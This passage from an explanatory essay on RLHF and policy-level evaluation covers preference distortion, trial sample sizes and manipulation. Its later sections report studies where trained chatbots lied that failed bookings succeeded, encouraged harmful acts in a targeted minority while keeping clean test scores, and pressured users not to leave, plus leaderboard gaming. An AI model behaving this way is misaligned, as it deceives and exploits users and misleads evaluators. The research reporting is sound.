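when there are many possible answers. This is about 1.08 for λ = 1 and 2.53 for λ = 5. Nash learning achieves exactly this limit. RLHF without a KL penalty does worse, but its distortion is at most the square of the limit, or 6.4 for λ = 5. More comparisons per person could in principle reveal the minority. To help them, however, a method would have to be willing to choose an answer that loses a majority vote against every alternative.

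Limiting how far the model can move from its starting point can make RLHF far worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially with λ. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example in which nearly all the comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The rewards for the other two answers then reflect how well each does against that rare answer, not which of them people prefer. RLHF has to choose between these two, and it picks the one that hardly anybody values.

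Haghtalab, an author of the earlier paper, also co-wrote *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a reply that analyses RLHF more favourably. According to this analysis, RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one if the rewards are capped before training and the answers that people compare come from the starting model. If the answers come from elsewhere, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The two results are compatible because the exponential loss in the earlier paper came from an extreme mismatch. A developer can avoid most of this loss by collecting comparisons on the starting model's own answers.

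### One model for everyone, or one for each group

A high average can still leave some groups badly off. In October 2026, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth tested this in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees from the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and gave the algorithms only these comparisons. They then used the ratings of people left out of training to measure how well each algorithm served those people.

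They looked at six overlapping groups. One included everyone, and the others were defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For each group, they compared the coffee its members received with the best single lottery over coffees for that group. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst.

| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
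| New method, with a different lottery for different groups | 1.08 |
| Each coffee a quarter of the time | 1.12 |
| New method, with one lottery for everyone | 1.25 |
| Nash learning, with one lottery for everyone | 1.28 |

Both methods that learned one lottery for everyone made people happier on average than serving the coffees at random. But several subgroups, including the worst-off one, would have been happier with random serving.

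The new method keeps a lottery for each group and gives each person a weighted mixture of the lotteries for the groups they belong to. When someone makes a comparison, the method updates the lottery for every group that includes them. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the method achieves the distortion limit of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once. If the members of a group share a favourite that the method is free to choose, the group's distortion approaches 1.

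In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The worst-group distortion was 1.07 for the new method and 1.36 for Nash learning. Choosing an answer at random did worst this time, at 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were wrong. Random choice had protected minorities in the coffee test because all four coffees were at least drinkable.

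These tests are small and have a handful of options. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at some of the data. A developer would have to know which groups each user belongs to, and groups that nobody defined get no guarantee of their own.

Serving people differently would also resolve the Ostrogorski example, since 40% of users could have X and 60% could have Y. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of diners who split up and go to different restaurants. They warn that it can divide people unnecessarily and isn't always possible, for instance when a government adopts one system for all its citizens. Serving people differently can also destroy properties that only a judgment of the whole policy can protect. If supporters of each party got a model that wrote speeches only for their own side, everyone might be satisfied with the answers they saw, but no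 user would have an even-handed model.

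## What a policy-level verdict costs and how much it can teach

A developer who gives each group of users its own model also has to test each model only on its own group, and a small group rarely reveals a new model's effect. Trials need a lot of people because whether someone keeps using a chatbot depends on their job, their holidays and much else besides the model. The developer may learn little even from a clear result, because it can show that people prefer one model without showing what to change in the other.

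### How many users a trial needs

Suppose a share p of users stay with the old model, and the developer wants to detect a change of d in that share. With n users in each group, the measured difference between the groups has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). By the usual convention, a result is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens only 5% of the time when the models are equally good. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must exceed that threshold by another 0.84 standard errors, making 2.8 in total. Setting d to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

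n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

If 40% of users stay, detecting a change of half a percentage point takes 16 × 0.24 / 0.005², or about 154,000 users in each group. Because the formula divides by the square of the change, detecting a tenth of a point takes 25 times as many, about 3.8 million.

Companies care about changes this small. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommendation system, reports improvements that raised the time people spent in the app by about 0.3%. A 0.3% rise in a retention rate of 40% would be 0.12 percentage points, and a trial would need about 2.7 million users per group to detect it. Detecting a larger effect, such as a rise from 10% to 13% (the size of Chai's best gains), takes fewer than 2,000 users per group.

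Detecting an increase in a rare harm takes many users, even when the increase is large. Suppose a harm affects 0.07% of users, OpenAI's estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania, and a new model raises that by a fifth, to 0.084%. A trial would need about 570,000 users per group to detect the rise. About 400 users would suffer the harm in the old model's group and 480 in the new model's. OpenAI also says such conversations are hard to detect. If the developer's classifier flagged one person by mistake for every person it flagged correctly, the trial would need twice as many users.

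A small pre-launch trial is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. With 10,000 users per group, a developer can reliably detect a change in retention only if it is at least about two points, and an increase in the rare harm only if the number of people affected rises from about 7 to at least about 22. Meta had the same problem before it launched its social chatbots. Nie and colleagues report that three small early trials all pointed towards higher engagement, but some of the confidence intervals included zero. After the launch, Meta typically gave each group 10% of its traffic.

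Developers can run the trial with fewer users if they adjust for how active each person was beforehand. If activity before the trial and activity during it have a correlation of 0.5, the adjustment cuts the required number of users by a quarter. It doesn't help with new users, who have no past activity.

### Time, and the people who get the worse model

If 10,000 new people join each day, a trial measuring day-30 retention with 154,000 users in each of two groups takes about two months. Enrolling the users takes one month, and the last people to join need another month to reach day 30. A developer running such trials one after another could complete about six a year. Testing more models at once saves time, but each extra model needs another 154,000 users.

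Some users also get a worse model than they would have otherwise. In the rare-harm example, the new model would harm about 80 extra people in a trial large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the problem. The developer can start with a small group and enlarge it only if nothing looks wrong, which limits the damage from large and obvious faults. Checking the results every day also helps, but each check is another chance for a false alarm, so the developer has to set a stricter threshold.

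A developer with many candidates can drop the weak ones early. *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for doing this, developed with Glance, a company that shows content cards on phone lock screens. Glance's staff produce hundreds of cards an hour, and each card expires within 48 hours. The method shows every card to some users, drops those that are unlikely to be the best, and divides the next users among the rest. In a field experiment, a version of it increased the time each user spent by 4.32% and clicks by 7.48%, compared with the company's existing neural network. However, people click on a card within seconds, and a developer who has to wait a month to learn whether people stay with a model has little chance to drop weak candidates early.

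### How much one verdict can teach

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. An annotator who picks the best of K models conveys at most log₂ K bits, which is one bit for two models, three for eight, and only about ten for a thousand.

A comparison between two outputs also gives at most one bit, but a developer can collect many comparisons. OpenAI's annotators compared answers to about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT. If they made one comparison per prompt, those could have provided up to 33,000 bits. A two-model trial with 307,000 users provides at most one bit if the developer learns only which model won.

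These are upper limits, reached only if every candidate was equally likely to win and the verdict is reliable. If one model was the clear favourite, confirming that it is better teaches the developer less than one bit. Noise also reduces the information. Suppose each comparison of outputs has a right answer and annotators find it 73% of the time. Each comparison then gives only about 0.16 bits, so 33,000 comparisons give roughly 5,200 bits, or fewer if many of the prompts are similar.

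Annotators can disagree a lot, as Nie and colleagues found when three people judged how engaging the replies in each pair were. Training a reward model on these judgments left its accuracy at predicting a randomly chosen annotator's judgment at about 60%, but raised its accuracy from 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed.

A trial can also show more than which model won. It might measure retention, thumbs-up rates and complaints, and show how large each difference is. If people rank all K candidates instead of only picking the best, they provide up to log₂(K!) bits, which is 4.6 bits for four models instead of 2.

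More important, the number of bits doesn't measure how useful they are. An annotator who has no preference between heads and tails might click on one at random. Nobody could predict these clicks, so a million of them contain a million bits, but the developer can't learn from them whether the annotator wants a fair coin. The developer could learn this from a single choice between a fair coin and a coin that always lands heads, which gives at most one bit.

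### Finding the answers that earned the verdict

Credit assignment gets harder as the verdict covers more answers. Suppose a model has a million conversations in a month and retention falls by a percentage point. The cause could be a rude tone, bad code or one badly handled topic.

The obvious approach is to penalize every answer a little, but this takes a lot of data. If a user received 200 answers and left, training could make all 200 slightly less likely. Over many users, the effects on good answers should cancel out, because good answers also appear in the histories of people who stayed. But if each answer adds about the same amount of random variation to the verdict, the developer needs about 200 times as many examples of an answer as they would if people judged each answer separately.

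The developer could instead look for kinds of answers that are more common among people who leave. Suppose a certain mistake lowers a person's chance of staying from 40% to 39%. Detecting that drop takes about 19,000 people who saw the mistake, plus a much larger group who didn't. If 1% of users see it, the developer needs data on 1.9 million people. Even then, the mistake may not be why people leave. People who ask about tax returns may see more mistakes and also leave in April because they have finished their taxes.

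Choosing among finished models avoids credit assignment altogether, since the developer keeps or rejects each model as a whole. The drawback is that no verdict can improve on the best candidate. (It is a separate question whether such weak selection also makes the verdict harder to game.)

A developer can learn more by changing one setting at a time, because it can then credit that setting with the result. Meta trained two models from the same starting point and varied only the prompts, using prompts from people on the latest model for one and prompts from earlier versions for the other. According to Nie and colleagues, the recent prompts raised the depth of engagement by 10.6% and its breadth by 1.6%. In another trial, which varied only the training algorithm, breadth was 1.52% higher with GRPO than with an online form of DPO.

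Testing several changes together takes fewer users than testing each one separately. Three optional changes give eight possible models, and the developer can assign users to them at random. Half the users get each change, so the developer can measure each change's average effect with the same 307,000 people. However, the developer has to train eight models, and the number doubles with every extra change. Detecting an interaction between two changes also takes about four times as many users as detecting a single change's effect of the same size. OpenAI suspected this kind of interaction in HH, the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

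### Letting people rank whole demonstrations

Evolutionary search can use verdicts on whole policies to change all of a model's parameters. The developer makes random changes to the parameters, keeps the version that people prefer, and repeats. Nobody has to know which action led to the verdict, but people have to judge every new version separately.

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag found a way to reduce the number of verdicts. They trained a simulated robot, controlled by a small neural network with 121 parameters, to cross a maze. A program acted as the expert and ranked each new demonstration against the earlier ones, preferring whichever run reached the target sooner or got closer to it.

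Their method groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into recurring situations, then describes each demonstration by the share of time the robot spent in each one. It gives every situation a weight, so that the total for a demonstration is

estimated value = sum over situations of weight × share of time

and chooses the weights to match the expert's ranking as closely as possible. The robot then tries 70 random variations by itself and scores each one with this estimate, plus a bonus for behaving differently from earlier demonstrations. It shows the expert only the best. On average, the robot reached the target after 39 demonstrations, compared with 140 when the evolutionary search relied directly on the expert's preferences.

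The weights assign credit by showing which situations seem to contribute to a good ranking. But the estimate is an average of fixed scores, so it can't represent a preference for a fair coin. An expert could express that preference in the ranking, but the method would lose it.

In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag call comparisons the least demanding way to use an expert's knowledge, since they require only "a few bits" of information. The expert doesn't have to write a reward function or know how to do the task. *APRIL*, a follow-up to the 2011 work, added active learning to the choice of demonstrations. For a chatbot, though, even 39 verdicts could be too many. If each verdict took a month-long trial, 39 would take more than three years, and the 140 needed without the estimate would take nearly twelve.

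Developers of chatbots therefore usually predict the overall verdict from single answers, as Chai did with its reward model. This brings back output-level judgment, and the predictions can be systematically wrong. Nie and colleagues found several such problems when they tried to predict users' reactions. People often gave the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to the useful clarifying question before it, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. People also tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictor learned to reward flattery. Some uses, such as romantic role-play, had a different ratio of positive to negative reactions than others, so the predictor could score well by recognising the use instead of assessing the answer's quality. Meta therefore decided not to use these predictions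 as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### Why the same action can earn praise or blame

Judgments of single actions can also depend on the whole policy. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog behaved that way for two rounds. In the third round, it always took the "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but went the long way round. People rated every step from −50 to 50.

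The first step of the third round was the same for everyone, but its average rating was +9.8 after a bad dog, −18.3 after an alright one and −10.8 after a good one. The difference between the last two groups was not significant. Whether people praised or criticised the step depended on whether it was an improvement.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the agent usually does. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about +1. Once the agent learns to take the best one, the middle action's advantage falls to about −1. An algorithm that treats old praise as a permanent score can therefore learn the wrong behavior.

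Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each rating to change the policy straight away instead of storing it as a fixed reward. People take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so COACH applies the rating to slightly earlier actions, with less effect on older ones. If the effect shrinks by 10% per step, an action ten steps back gets about a third of the full effect. The researchers used COACH to teach a real robot five behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended it to an agent that learned from screen images in Minecraft. Giving older actions less credit makes sense when the trainer reacts within a second, but it does little to identify which of last month's answers made a user leave.

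### Judging decisions apart from their results

People who compare two clips of behaviour may be judging the results or the decisions. Suppose one car picks up a coin while driving away from its destination, and another heads straight there but hasn't arrived when the clip ends. The first car has earned more reward so far, but the second has made better decisions. A clip's partial return is the total reward earned during it, and its regret is how far its decisions fell short of the best ones.

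Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that they could influence which standard people used. After training, people's choices closely matched the standard they had learned. Rewording the question also helped, but only in some settings. When people had to apply their training to a new task, they didn't follow one of the standards at all, possibly because they were tired. A developer who wants verdicts on decisions should therefore ask about decisions, since more verdicts on results won't provide them.

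Regret also depends on who made the clip. Suppose a robot makes a sensible first move and then fumbles. An algorithm that assumes an ideal policy made the clip may blame bad luck for the failure, or conclude that the first move was a mistake. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, avoid this by labelling each clip with the policy that produced it. They define the regret of an action as

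regret = value under the best policy − value of taking this action and then continuing with the labelled policy

If the best policy would earn 20 from here and the clumsy one earns 10 after the first move, the regret is 10. The algorithm can attribute that loss to the clumsy policy's later behaviour instead of to chance. The judge still compares clips rather than whole policies.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with four datasets for each. It had a higher success rate than a similar method without labels in 22 of the 24 tests, and the highest of all four methods in 14. On one dataset that mixed clips from different policies, it picked objects from a bin 84% of the time, compared with 18% for the similar method. But on the same dataset it opened a door only 34% of the time, while a method that learned a reward model did so 44% of the time. A program generated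 the preferences by judging clips on their estimated regret. This suited a method based on regret, and human judges might not behave the same way.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the idea to language models by measuring regret under the usual KL penalty. It argues that this makes it easier to learn from feedback on intermediate reasoning steps, before the model has reached a result to judge.

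### Retraining every few hours

Some companies now shorten the delay between a user's reaction and a change to the model. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people using the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, updates all the model's parameters, and tests the result before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

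Speed matters because rewards are most useful for training the model whose outputs received them. Cursor says its training method for Tab, which suggests code as people type, needs suggestions from the version being trained. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next step takes the company 1.5 to 2 hours. Training on real reactions can also work slightly better than training on predicted ones. In trials of the OneRec-V2 recommender, training on users' feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training with a reward model.

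Cursor can update its model every five hours because most user reactions arrive within an hour and concern a particular edit. These reactions are mostly judgments of single outputs, even though they come from real users. Retention can't guide such frequent updates, because someone who stays for 30 days could have used 144 versions, and their decision to stay isn't a verdict on any one of them. The company could test whether frequent retraining helps by keeping another group of users on a fixed version.

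Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work on longer tasks and receive user feedback only every few hours or less often. The feedback would be clearer, because users would judge a complete result instead of one edit. But Cursor would have fewer verdicts to train on, and each would cover more actions.

| Method | Verdicts needed | Delay | Main cost | What it can train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
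| Comparing single outputs | Tens of thousands | Minutes per comparison | Annotators' time | All of a model's parameters |
| Comparing sets of outputs | About 3,000 pairs of sets in the random-integer experiment | Minutes, or longer for large sets | Several times as much reading per verdict | All of a model's parameters, using a set-level loss |
| Ranking demonstrations of whole policies | 39 on average in the maze | The length of each demonstration | An expert's attention | A small controller, with 121 parameters in the maze |
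| Hands-on testing by experts | A few | Hours or days | Skilled staff | Nothing directly, but it can guide the choice of a finished model |
| Deployment trial | One result per trial, from thousands to millions of users | Days, or more than a month for day-30 retention | Users who get the worse model | A few settings, or the choice of a finished model |
| Predicting users' reactions to single answers | Many logged reactions | Short once the developer has the logs | Biased predictions | All of a model's parameters, one answer at a time |
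| Frequent retraining on users' reactions | Reactions from billions of tokens of use per round | About five hours at Cursor | Fast infrastructure and very large batches of data | All of a model's parameters, mostly from reactions to single outputs |

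## Whether judging whole policies resists or invites manipulation

Even a large trial or a patient panel of judges can be manipulated. Judging a larger unit than a single output helps against some kinds of manipulation but makes others worse. Training can teach a model to win approval by flattering people, misleading them or making them feel guilty about leaving. A developer can test dozens of versions and publish only the best score, or show judges only the best answers. Voters can back their preferred company's model regardless of what it says.

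### What repetition reveals

People who miss a trick the first time may catch it later. Suppose a model flatters the user in every answer, subtly enough that a reader notices only 5% of the time. Someone who reads one answer has a 5% chance of noticing. For someone who reads fifty, the chance is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Fifty people who each read one answer would also have a 92% chance of producing at least one complaint. But a lone complaint would be one vote against 49, and a reward model trained on those votes would learn to reward the flattery. If fifty people each read fifty answers, about 46 of them would notice the flattery, and they could mark down the whole model.

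This arithmetic is only right if every answer gives readers an independent chance to notice, which is doubtful because people differ. If one reader in twenty spots every instance and the others never spot any, the average is still 5%, but only 5% of readers will notice, however much they read. If half of readers notice 10% of instances and the other half notice none, about half will have noticed by the fiftieth answer. Readers may also get used to flattery. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot. But the fifth "brilliant question" in a row looks more suspicious than the first, so repetition could help more than the formula implies.

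The result also depends on how often the model flatters the user. If it does so in only one answer in ten, someone who reads fifty answers has a 22% chance of noticing.

Some deceptions, like uneven treatment of rival politicians, show up only when a judge compares conversations. A model might tell one user that rent control works and another that it fails, depending on what each seems to believe. Random sampling would often miss this. If 0.5% of conversations are about rent control, split evenly between supporters and opponents, a sample of 100 conversations has only about a 5% chance of including at least one of each. A judge who can write prompts could instead ask once as a supporter and once as an opponent, then compare the two answers.

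### Weak selection, repeated many times

Unlike reinforcement learning, choosing among finished models limits how much manipulation a developer can select for. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is seriously manipulative, and users would always prefer it. A developer who releases the users' favourite of five candidates will release a manipulative one at most five times in 1,000.

But if training has already made manipulation common among the candidate models, a single choice between them is enough to release a manipulative one, as may have happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

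The researcher Daniel Paleka argues that selection can also add up over repeated A/B tests, which could gradually turn chatbots into products that keep people around instead of helping them. Any update to a language model changes many behaviours, including some that nobody meant to change. If a company releases only the updates that do well on retention, the side effects that survive will tend to be ones that retain users. Paleka compares this to evolution, with updates as the mutations. The surviving traits might include agreeing with users, hiding uncertainty so that users don't try a rival, or teaching them a little less each time so that they have to come back.

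This works slowly at first. Suppose half of a company's proposed updates make its model slightly clingier and half make it slightly less so, and 55% of the clingier updates and 45% of the others pass the trials. Out of 100 proposals, about 27.5 clingier updates and 22.5 of the others pass, a net shift of five steps toward clinginess. Chance alone would typically move the model about seven steps in either direction, so nobody could tell that selection was at work. After 1,000 proposals, the net shift is 50 steps, compared with about 22 from chance.

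Useful updates also keep people coming back, so the same process favours helpfulness. Paleka worried that real improvements are harder to find than tricks. He conceded that the selection pressure is low, at about one bit per trial, and doubted that A/B tests had yet done much to shape models' behaviour. He thought this might be changing, partly because OpenAI bought Statsig, a company that makes A/B testing software, in September 2025.

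### When the model changes what people want

A user who has spent a month with a model knows more about it than a stranger does, but the model has also had a month to change the user. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with a version of reinforcement learning in which a person's reward function can change. At each step t, the person is in a cognitive state θₜ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can alter that state, and therefore how the person scores whatever happens next. A system that tries to please people as it goes along maximises

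sum over steps of (reward for step t, as judged by the person in state θₜ)

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this, so he scores the first one at −100. After that he likes them, and scores each one at +100. Over T steps, the system collects

−100 + 100 × (T − 1) = 100 × (T − 2)

Suppose leaving Bob alone earns no reward. A system that maximizes reward over only one step will leave him alone, since converting him would earn it -100. Over thirty steps, converting him earns 2,800.

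Judging individual outputs therefore gives the better result here, provided that someone does so before the system changes Bob. After thirty days, Bob sincerely prefers the manipulative system. A larger trial would only add votes from other people the system had converted.

Holding the system to Bob's original preferences isn't a general solution. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist from the start, a system that served those preferences would show him conspiracy theories forever, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. People also change in ways they are glad about. The numbers would be the same if the system persuaded Bob to take up a sport he dreaded and then loved, and many people would approve of that.

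Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what a system should optimize for when people's preferences can change, and find flaws in all of them. Some allow influence that people would object to. Others are so cautious that the system may do nothing in many situations. Optimizing only for the near future removes some of the system's incentives to influence people but can create others.

A developer can at least detect the influence by randomly assigning people to different versions of the model. It could ask them what they want from the model at the start and again a month later. If users of one version changed their minds much more than users of another, the version caused the difference. The developer would still have to decide whether to respect users' earlier or later wishes.

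### Models that choose their targets

A model can also treat a few users very differently from everyone else. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the settings, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

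In one setting, the user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model lower when it admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

In another setting, the model acted as a therapist and saw a short description of each user. Some users approved when it encouraged them to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, while the others approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. It did this even when the descriptions didn't call those users gullible.

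The therapy conversations had only one reply each, so these were output-level judgments, and the problem came from who made them. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to target because a model usually has no information about them. Users reveal a good deal about themselves, and more over a month than in one message. The researchers also trained models over conversations of up to ten steps. They saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but the training was unstable, and they expect better long-term training methods to make manipulation more effective.

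A quick look at the whole policy could easily miss this behaviour. For the model that targeted 2% of users, a random sample of fifty conversations would include none of those users 36% of the time. That model also had the same scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as before training.

Two attempts to fix the problem had side effects. Williams and colleagues added safety examples until they made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the model then stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

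Matched prompts work better. Williams and colleagues gave the model two almost identical users, one independent and one easily led, and anyone reading the two replies together could see that its advice differed. But the judge has to guess which trait the model responds to, and a model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

A deployment trial might well reward this model. The targeted users like its answers, so they raise its average rating, and some may come back more often.

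### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companies whose chatbots act as friends or partners have a commercial reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and said goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes used some form of emotional pressure to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth, the wellbeing app Flourish, never did this.

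The researchers then tested whether the pressure works. They had 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for fifteen minutes, then randomly varied its reply to their goodbye. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in an imagined conversation and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The two experiments used slightly different neutral replies.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages the user sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
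|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Mentions that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Protests that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Begs the user to stay | 0.93 | 70.0 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer, so a trial that measured session length would have favoured every one of them. Enjoyment didn't explain this. In another experiment, with 1,160 participants, the "one more thing" reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 but didn't change how much people expected to enjoy continuing. The reply worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The researchers also examined messages from some of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, and about three-quarters of these people said again that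 they wanted to leave.

Retention data might reveal the begging and the arm-grabbing, since both made people much more inclined to quit. It probably wouldn't reveal the "one more thing" reply, which had the largest effect on conversation length and no significant effect on the intention to quit. Yet people who read that reply rated it as more manipulative than the neutral one. So a rater who reads a single goodbye exchange can catch a tactic that might score well on usage data.

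The evidence on retention is indirect, because the researchers measured at most ten extra minutes of conversation and asked about intentions, but didn't check who came back. Their audit also can't show whether the replies came from training, the companies' instructions or the characters the chatbots were playing. Chai, which has openly optimised its chatbots for retention, had the lowest rate of pressure among the five apps that used it, so selecting for retention doesn't always produce this behaviour.

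Later studies looked at longer relationships. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared parts of their chats. Some companions claimed to need the user's care or kept escalating the relationship, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending it. The sample is too small to show how common this behaviour is, but a judge who saw only one message might not recognise a gradual escalation.

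*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. This is a correlation, and people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to bring up romance.

Developers can now test for some of these tactics before launch. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) gives an AI judge a list of hooks to look for, such as withholding information to create suspense or telling users that the chatbot has been waiting for them. *CompanionSafe* (2026) has a simulated user try to leave over several turns and checks whether the companion pressures them to stay.

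### Rating advice after seeing what happened

People often rate a chatbot's advice before they know whether it was good. They have to predict how things will turn out, and the chatbot can make them too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows raters a likely outcome before they rate the advice.

In their main test, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer can't. Suppose the customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying one without it scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. If the customer buys one with 8K, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable television divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable one costs $800 scores 0.8.

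The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given immediately after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the customer had learned whether the purchase met their needs. During training, a language model played the customers, gave the ratings and simulated the outcomes, so nobody had to wait for real ones. The simulated outcomes may be wrong, but they don't have to depend on what the chatbot told the customer, and when they don't, the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

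Two hundred people then tried the finished chatbots, with half using each version. They rated the service right after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product was suitable.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
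| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The differences in hindsight rating and in the value of the decision were both large, at about 0.8 standard deviations. People who used the version trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, but they liked it just as much at the time. In one example, a chatbot trained this way said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

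Each person in this study still judged only one conversation at a time, so the improvement came from better information rather than from judging more of the policy's behavior at once. A month of use gives people some of the same information, which is the best reason to expect a delayed verdict on a whole policy to resist manipulation. But the method suits advice that a customer can check, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. A flattered user may never find out that their business plan was poor, and hindsight wouldn't have helped Bob, because by then he was happy with the conspiracy theories.

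### Private tests and public leaderboards

The manipulation discussed so far comes from the model, but public leaderboards show that developers and voters can distort a verdict too. On the best-known leaderboard, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators fit the Bradley–Terry formula to millions of votes to give each model a single score. This score describes a whole policy, and companies advertise it that way, even though voters judge single answers. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64% of the time.

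Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models.) The team found that some companies had tested many versions privately and could choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 in the months before releasing Llama 4.

As with Slingshot's system prompts, if a company picks the version with the best score, that score will tend to overstate how good the version is, even if all the versions are identical. Suppose a company enters 27 copies of the same model, and each copy's score has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. If that copy then receives as many new votes as it had before, the excess falls to about 10 points, because the new votes aren't skewed by the selection and count for half the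 total.

Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1069 and 1052. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is unremarkable. Still, four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of a larger model that they entered scored 1097 and 1059.

The size of the advantage is in dispute. In their simulations, Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage, but about 50 points for twenty versions in another. LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. It also said private testing was open to every company.

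New votes remove the luck, but a company that tests 27 different versions also learns which one voters really prefer, and that advantage lasts. In a statement reported by The Decoder, the operators said it is good if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That is fair if voters prefer better answers, but if they like flattery or confident formatting, the company has found the version that flatters or formats best, and new votes will keep its score high.

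Something like this happened with Llama 4, when people on LMArena voted on a policy that the public couldn't download. In a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was a custom model optimised for human preference. LMArena then added the publicly available version as a separate entry.

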